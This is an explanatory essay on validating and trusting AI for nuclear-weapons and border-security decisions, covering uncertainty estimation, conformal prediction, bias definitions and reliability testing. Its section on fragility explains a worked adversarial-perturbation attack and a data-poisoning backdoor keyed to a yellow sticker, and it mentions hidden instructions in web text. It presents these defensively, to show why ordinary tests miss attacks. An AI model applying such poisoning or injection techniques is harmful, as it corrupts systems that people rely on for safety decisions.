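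A later comparison by a different group suggests that dropout was a poor choice. In *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Iversen, Renard and Baum (2026) tested seven methods on about 292,000 measurements, using cell lines that were absent from the training data. Dropout was overconfident, so its 90 per cent intervals contained the true response less than 90 per cent of the time. Its uncertainty estimates were also poor at identifying errors. Keeping only the tenth of predictions with the lowest estimated uncertainty reduced dropout's mean squared error by about a quarter, from 0.255 to 0.192. The same selection reduced the error of an ensemble of ten networks by 64 per cent. The cancer project used a higher dropout rate for prediction than for training, so its results might have differed somewhat.

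A high overall score can also be misleading. The ensemble's predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the measurements across all drugs, but only about 0.44 for a typical single drug. Some drugs are more potent than others, and a model that has learned this will score well overall, but it may still be little help in deciding which patients should receive a particular drug.

### How researchers estimate the errors now

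Bayesian methods treat the network's weights as uncertain. Instead of settling on one set of weights w, they give every possible set a probability, which depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. The prediction y for a new case x is an average over all of them:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | data) dw

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) explains that nobody can calculate a large network's uncertainty exactly, so researchers approximate it. Dropout requires little computation. Ensembles require more, because researchers have to train several networks separately, but the review notes that the confidence of ensembles may be better calibrated.

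In the ensemble that Iversen and colleagues favoured, each network predicts both a response and a variance, and

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their predictions.

The average of the networks' variances estimates the chance variation, while the disagreement between their predictions reflects lack of knowledge. If three networks predict 4, 5 and 6, each with a variance of 1, the average variance is 1 and the variance of the predictions is 0.67, for a total of 1.67. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but networks that share a design and most of their training data can agree on the same mistake.

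Such methods do not guarantee that a 90 per cent interval will contain the truth 90 per cent of the time, as *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee under one condition and works with almost any model. *LSTM-conformal forecasting-based bitcoin forecasting method for enhancing reliability* (2025) describes a simple version. The researcher trains a model, applies it to n held-out cases and ranks the errors from smallest to largest. A 90 per cent interval then extends above and below each new prediction by the error at rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

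With 99 held-out cases, a 90 per cent interval extends either side of the prediction by the 90th smallest held-out error. If that error is 8 and the model predicts 50 for a new case, the interval runs from 42 to 58. If the new case and the held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest held-out error is therefore at least 90 per cent. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, though the intervals will then be wide.

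The 90 per cent is an average over all cases, so the rate may be low for the cases that matter most. Suppose one case in ten is hard. If the intervals contain the truth for 95 per cent of the easy cases but only 45 per cent of the hard ones, the overall rate is still 90 per cent.

High confidence also requires a lot of data. For a target of 99.9 per cent, the rule uses the 100th smallest error, but there are just 99, so only an infinitely wide interval would meet the guarantee. The researcher would need at least 999 held-out cases to get a finite interval. This makes the method hard to apply to whole weapons, for which there are relatively few full-scale experiments.

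### When the new cases are different

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a model and those it is later used on. It breaks the condition that conformal prediction relies on, so the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that 60 of the 99 held-out errors in the example were below 4, and that a change of instrument then doubles every error. An interval of 8 on either side now contains the truth only when the error would have been below 4 before the change, which is about 60 per cent of the time. The software will still report 90 per cent until someone compares new predictions with new measurements.

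A model's uncertainty estimate sometimes warns that new data differs from what the model was trained on. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Machine Learning for Scientific and High Performance Computing* (2019) shows a network producing an unusable result on a scan unlike its training data. The network's dropout uncertainty was also high, which Sandia read as a sign not to trust the model there. Iversen and colleagues tested several shifts by training models on one drug dataset and applying them to others. They measured how often a shifted case received a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Every method but one detected the shift when gene activity in the new dataset had been measured with a different technology. When the technology was the same and the remaining differences were mainly biological, the score was only about 0.6.

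An ageing stockpile could cause the harder kind of shift. If the weapons' materials change gradually, a learned model may keep giving its predictions the level of confidence that was justified for the old data.

### What the weapons laboratories allow

Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, set out how the weapons simulation programme intends to use AI. They note that much of industry is less rigorous than the programme about verification, validation and uncertainty quantification, and say that the programme must keep its tools trustworthy as it adds learned models. Until researchers resolve the open questions about trust, the programme will use AI in high-consequence decisions only if the solution has been validated or a human is in the loop.

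These are sensible limits, but the strategy does not specify an acceptable error rate or a minimum ratio of margin to uncertainty, so their effect depends largely on what the laboratories accept as validation. A designer reviewing a bad prediction may catch it if they can rerun the full simulation or consult an experiment, but probably won't if they see only the prediction and its error bar.

The research plans resemble Kusnezov's loop. The programme plans to build physical laws into learned models and to use simulations to make up for the shortage of experimental data. It reports surrogates up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, with a limited loss of accuracy. But a model trained mainly on simulations will inherit their errors, and testing it on more simulations will not reveal them. The Department of Energy's undated web page *AI* also promotes surrogates, along with "digital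 twins", or computer replicas of existing weapons, for predicting ageing. It describes gains in speed but mentions no requirement for error estimates.

Ahrens and colleagues expect AI to help reduce the design margins in specifications for the environments a weapon must withstand, and to do so before experimental data are available. This goal fits poorly with the strategy's caution, because those margins also protect against errors that nobody has thought of, which a learned model's uncertainty estimate may miss. Reducing them early would be reasonable only if the laboratories had already checked the model's error estimates against experiments in closely similar conditions.

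## Trustworthiness, explanation and the search for failures

An error estimate covers only part of what a decision maker needs to know about a learned model. In his 2021 slides, Kusnezov called for trustworthy AI that is "accurate with high confidence, proven to be unbiased and reliable". He didn't define these terms, and a system can easily have one of these properties without the others.

### What the words could mean

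Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, which can be a poor guide when the important cases are rare. If 100 bags in 10,000 contain a weapon, a scanner that passes every bag is 99 per cent accurate and never finds one. Officials also need calibrated confidence, because the right action often depends on a small probability. Suppose that searching a bag costs 1 and missing a weapon costs 1,000. A search is worthwhile whenever

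p × 1,000 > 1

where p is the probability that the bag contains a weapon, so a guard should search at anything above 0.1 per cent. A model that puts the chance at 0.05 per cent when it is really 0.2 per cent will look almost right and still lead to the wrong decision. Feddema (2021), in *Sandia's Trusted Artificial Intelligence Strategic Initiative*, warned that people often confuse the problem of prediction with the problem of decision. One of the Sandia projects in these slides aimed to take account of what each kind of error costs.

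"Unbiased" has several meanings, and they can conflict. Suppose customs officers screen 10,000 containers from each of two ports. At the first port 1,000 containers hold contraband, and at the second 200 do. A model catches 80 per cent of the contraband from each port, and 80 per cent of the containers it flags from each hold contraband. But it wrongly flags 200 of the 9,000 containers without contraband from the first port (2.2 per cent) and only 40 of the 9,800 from the second (0.4 per cent), so honest shippers at the first port are about five times as likely to face a needless inspection. As long as the ports send different shares of contraband, no useful model can have equal rates for both ports on all three measures unless it never flags a container without contraband.

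Nobody can prove a model unbiased until someone has chosen what "unbiased" means, and that choice is not purely technical. It is also unclear who is responsible for a biased system. The question came up in a podcast interview with Kusnezov (Killer Innovations, 2020) of whether the blame lies with whoever wrote the code or whoever collected the data.

Reliability means the system keeps performing where people use it, including after a camera or supplier changes. A good test score does not establish this, because distribution shift can make the score outdated.

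### Explainability

A system is explainable if people can find out how it reached an answer. Kusnezov seems to have said very little about this in public. The word "explainable" does not appear in his 2021 slides, and he did not raise the subject in a long interview about AI, ITSPmagazine's *AI is the 5th Industrial Revolution* (2024). While he was at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), its chief information officer, Eric Hysen, promised Congress that the department's AI would be "clearly explainable to the people we serve". The same testimony (DHS, 2023) lists Kusnezov as co-chair of the department's AI task force.

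Researchers at the Energy Department's laboratories asked more directly for explanations. Feddema (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Scientific and High Performance Computing at Sandia*, listed explainable algorithms among the laboratory's needs. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2021) held that in national security, scientists need to know how and why a system works, not only that it works. Symposium slides from Idaho National Laboratory (2023), which put understanding before trust, distinguished reliable AI, which does what it is supposed to do, from trustworthy AI, which people trust to do so, and from explainable AI, which people understand.

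That order seems too strict. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, because experience with patients showed that they were effective. Understanding a system doesn't guarantee that it is reliable either. Weapons designers wrote the tuned codes themselves, yet those codes could still match old tests because their errors cancelled out.

Explanations are most useful where tests are few. Suppose a network learns from 200 X-rays to spot cracked components and then gets every test case right. An explanation might show that it was relying on a label that one workshop sticks on its cracked parts, a flaw that testing on more X-rays from the same workshop would not have revealed. Tests are also few in much nuclear work. Feddema's 2021 slides describe the data for detecting aged or counterfeit weapon parts as very scarce, with unknown limits on what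 can be learned from them. Explanations need checking too, because a language model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that doesn't match how it computed its answer.

Kusnezov's description of trustworthy AI is better than Idaho's in one respect, because it concerns the system rather than its users' feelings. Sandia was looking for trustworthiness metrics that would predict user trust, but people can trust a bad system, and trust is partly personal. His silence on explanation is harder to defend for nuclear weapons, because nobody can run thousands of full-scale tests to make up for a missing explanation.

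### Why AI was fragile, and still is

"AI today is fragile", Kusnezov wrote in 2021, comparing it to the internet before people worried about cybersecurity. His examples came mostly from image recognition. Changing a single pixel could make a system misread a picture that looked the same to a person. People could impersonate someone else or avoid recognition, and a system could miss a stop sign. Attackers could also reverse-engineer a model or poison its training data.

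A simplified classifier shows how small changes can have large effects. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, adds up the results,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and reports a weapon if s is above zero. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the score by 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the score by about 0.02. A person would hardly notice either change. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but they often behave roughly like one when the changes are small. In a single-pixel attack, the attacker makes a large change to one pixel instead, and can find a suitable pixel by trying many of them.

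The hundredfold gap between the attack and the noise is a problem for validation because tests on ordinary cases only measure how a model performs when nobody is trying to defeat it. Weapons scientists can mostly rely on such tests, since corrosion doesn't deliberately exploit errors in a code, but a border agency can't, because smugglers will look for whatever the scanner misses.

Ordinary testing can completely miss data poisoning. An attacker might add training pictures of weapons that carry a small yellow sticker and label them harmless. The model then works normally, except that it classifies weapons with a yellow sticker as harmless. If none of the test pictures has a sticker, the test score won't reveal the problem.

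Kusnezov later contrasted these attacks with ordinary hacking, in which an adversary must insert code into a system. With AI, he told Federal News Network, "you don't even have to touch a system to subvert its intent". This is true of a disguised face at a checkpoint, but *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) found that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker can get into the system. A government that tested only for altered pixels would miss some of the easier attacks, such as tampering with the stored model or the software that runs it.

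Kusnezov's warning still applies, although AI has changed greatly since 2021 and his examples are dated. Image recognition is no longer the main concern. Many systems now read documents and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions in the text. The US standards institute, NIST, warned in 2024 that no foolproof defence against attacks on AI existed. When it finalised its guidelines on these attacks in 2025, it updated and reorganised the part on generative AI, which produces text and images. Shaw, Williams and colleagues still described AI tools as "known to be unreliable in several ways" in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (November 2025), citing invented facts, behaviour that departs from what users want, and vulnerability to attack.

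### More than a customer

Kusnezov concluded that the government "cannot afford to be simply a customer" for AI. It had to put the tools under stress and "understand how they fail so we know how to trust them". He argued that the private sector was driving the technology while government expertise fell behind and agencies had no trusted sources. He also warned that if partnerships with companies were merely transactional, progress would follow private interests that might not match the department's.

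The argument holds even if every company is honest, because a company may report its test results accurately and still never have tested its product on aged plutonium or on the cargo at a particular port. To find out how the product fails under those conditions, the buyer needs its own test cases, people who know how to attack the product, and enough access to do so.

The case for independent testing is strong. Kusnezov also wanted the government to help invent the technology, and the need for that is less clear. AI companies now have far more money and specialists for this work than a government laboratory, and they know their own models best. An aviation regulator can judge an engine without designing one, though it needs engineers who could follow the design. The main reason for the government to do its own research is that an agency that does none may struggle to hire or keep people who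 can test AI well.

The department's own AI work in 2021 did not put much weight on finding failures. Kusnezov's slides give a "rough snapshot" of it:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Research | 50% |
| Partnerships | 23% |
| Human-AI collaboration | 13% |
| Benchmarking | 5.6% |
| Public training datasets | 5.2% |
| Safety and security | 2% |
| Research workforce | 1% |
| Ethics and legal | 0% |

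It is unclear from the slides whether the shares are of projects or money. Killer Innovations had reported more than 600 AI projects across the department a year earlier. If the shares are of a similar number of projects, about 12 were on safety and security. Some of the "research" projects may also have involved looking for failures, so 2 per cent could be too low. Still, Kusnezov named uncertainty quantification and adversarial AI as hard problems on which the department should lead, and listed insufficient benchmarking among the barriers to progress. The figures suggest that the department had not yet acted much on his priorities.

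In October 2021 the department's AI office issued guidance with wording close to his. The guidance told staff to ask whether a system's outputs are "accurate, reliable and unbiased", who has access to them, and whether outsiders could learn about the model by probing it (Department of Energy, 2021). The office also offered a playbook of more than 100 risks and ways to reduce them. Such questions help people look for failures, but they don't define how many are acceptable.

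### At Homeland Security and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

At DHS, Kusnezov repeatedly discussed adversarial AI. In Defense One's *DHS Is Trying to Predict How AI Will Be Used for Harm* (2023), he argued that the department needed to know more about it and called for standards. He expected smart water and power systems to exchange instructions through embedded code "that we'll never be aware of". His directorate produced a study of adversarial AI, which CISA's *Partner AI Publications* describes as an introduction to the concepts, future threats and possible countermeasures.

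He came closest to a testing programme with a plan for places where the department could test and evaluate technology. AFCEA's *Leveraging AI To Keep Pace With Nonlinear Change* reported this as his priority, and gave facial recognition as an example of a technology whose vulnerabilities need deep analysis. The plan applied much the same idea, learning how the tools fail, to airports and borders. The interview does not mention an error rate that a system would have to meet.

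He seems to have talked much less about confidence margins in these years. His main theme was that the world had become "nonlinear", so experience was a poor guide to what came next. He told ITSPmagazine that people who prepare for a different future are "usually wrong" and should be free to change direction without anyone calling it a failure.

This is in tension with his earlier work, because validation uses past results to support predictions, and those results lose their value sooner if conditions change faster. The two positions are compatible if agencies repeat their tests often and make choices they can reverse. An agency can replace a disappointing scanner the next year, but a president who acts on a false warning of nuclear attack may have no chance to correct the mistake.

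At the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Kusnezov's programme dealt mainly with how AI and other new technologies could affect nuclear and biological security. NTI's announced aims for it include identifying risks and developing AI tools to detect the spread of nuclear weapons, but not testing AI systems. NTI's *FutureSafe Innovation Forum* was a series of public conversations. According to NatSec Tech's summary, Kusnezov stressed in December 2025 that fighting technology with technology is the only way forward.

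For the programme's first report, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts. They thank Kusnezov for guidance, but he did not write the report with them. They raise the concern that keeping a human in the loop for nuclear command decisions may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI and other technologies can undermine the information people use to decide. This weakens the weapons programme's rule that it may use AI in high-consequence decisions if a human is in the loop, since a person looking at the same data as the AI may approve the same mistake if an attacker has corrupted that data.

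### Three hundred thousand trials

A numerical target makes it possible to see how much testing "proven" reliability would take. According to Feddema, Sandia typically designs to "Five 9's" of reliability, or 99.999 per cent, which allows one failure in 100,000. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

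(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, it requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 474,000. A computer can run that many trials quickly, but someone has to judge the answers. At ten minutes each, 300,000 answers would take an expert 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years.

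Engineers can often reach such targets with far fewer tests by using backups. If a device fails only when two independent parts both fail, and each part fails once in 316 uses, the device fails about once in 100,000. Testers can check each part with roughly 950 trials. This works badly for learned models, because two models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the second model is wrong in one in ten of the cases where the first is wrong, the pair fails about once in 3,160 uses, roughly 30 times the target rate.

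General-purpose AI makes the test harder to define. The trials should resemble the cases the system will handle, but users can ask a chatbot almost anything, and attackers choose their questions deliberately. Each new version may also need a fresh set of trials. A model may even work differently when someone frames the same kind of task in another way.

Supporters of a strict standard can reply that an agency could certify a general-purpose model for one job, such as sorting X-rays from a particular type of scanner, and forbid other uses until it has tested those too. It could also set the reliability target according to the harm a failure would do, so a model that drafts memos wouldn't need five nines. On this reading, Kusnezov's standard applies to a particular use of a model, much as the weapons laboratories validate a code for an intended use. The agency would still need separate tests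 against attackers, because the rule of three holds only if the trials represent the cases to come.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Sometimes people can check an answer directly and don't need to trust the system that produced it. Mathematics is the clearest case, because an AI system can write proofs as code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A model that fails 99 times in 100 is still useful, because Lean rejects the failures.

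Kusnezov's distinctions still matter in such cases. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, which resembles verification. Someone must also check that this is the statement the mathematicians meant to prove, which is closer to validation. Most serious decisions have no equivalent of Lean, and no program can confirm, for example, that a warhead will still work in 20 years.

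Many practical uses fall between the two. Kusnezov told AFCEA that AI tools had made the department 50 times faster at producing leads in child exploitation cases. An investigator can examine a lead before acting on it, so a false one may do no more than waste time. The images the system rejects are a bigger worry, because nobody looks at them. The department could check a random sample of these. If 3,000 rejected images contained no missed victims, the department could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all rejected images contained one.

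The child exploitation figure also shows why waiting for proof can do harm. Kusnezov wrote in his 2021 slides that the department's problems "typically have a cost for inaction". Suppose the present method leads to 20 losses a year and an AI system would reduce them to 10. Each year spent gathering evidence that the system is almost perfectly reliable then leads to 10 losses that it would have prevented. An agency should compare the AI with its present method, which may never have been shown to be that reliable either.

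The best answer to this argument is that an average improvement can hide the risk of a rare disaster. If the same AI system also brings a 1 in 100 chance each year of a loss of 2,000, it adds an expected loss of 20 a year, and the total rises from 20 to 30. Ruling out a yearly risk that large by experience alone would take about 300 years without a disaster. Running the system at 300 sites for one year would provide equivalent evidence only if the sites failed independently, but sites running the same model may fail together.
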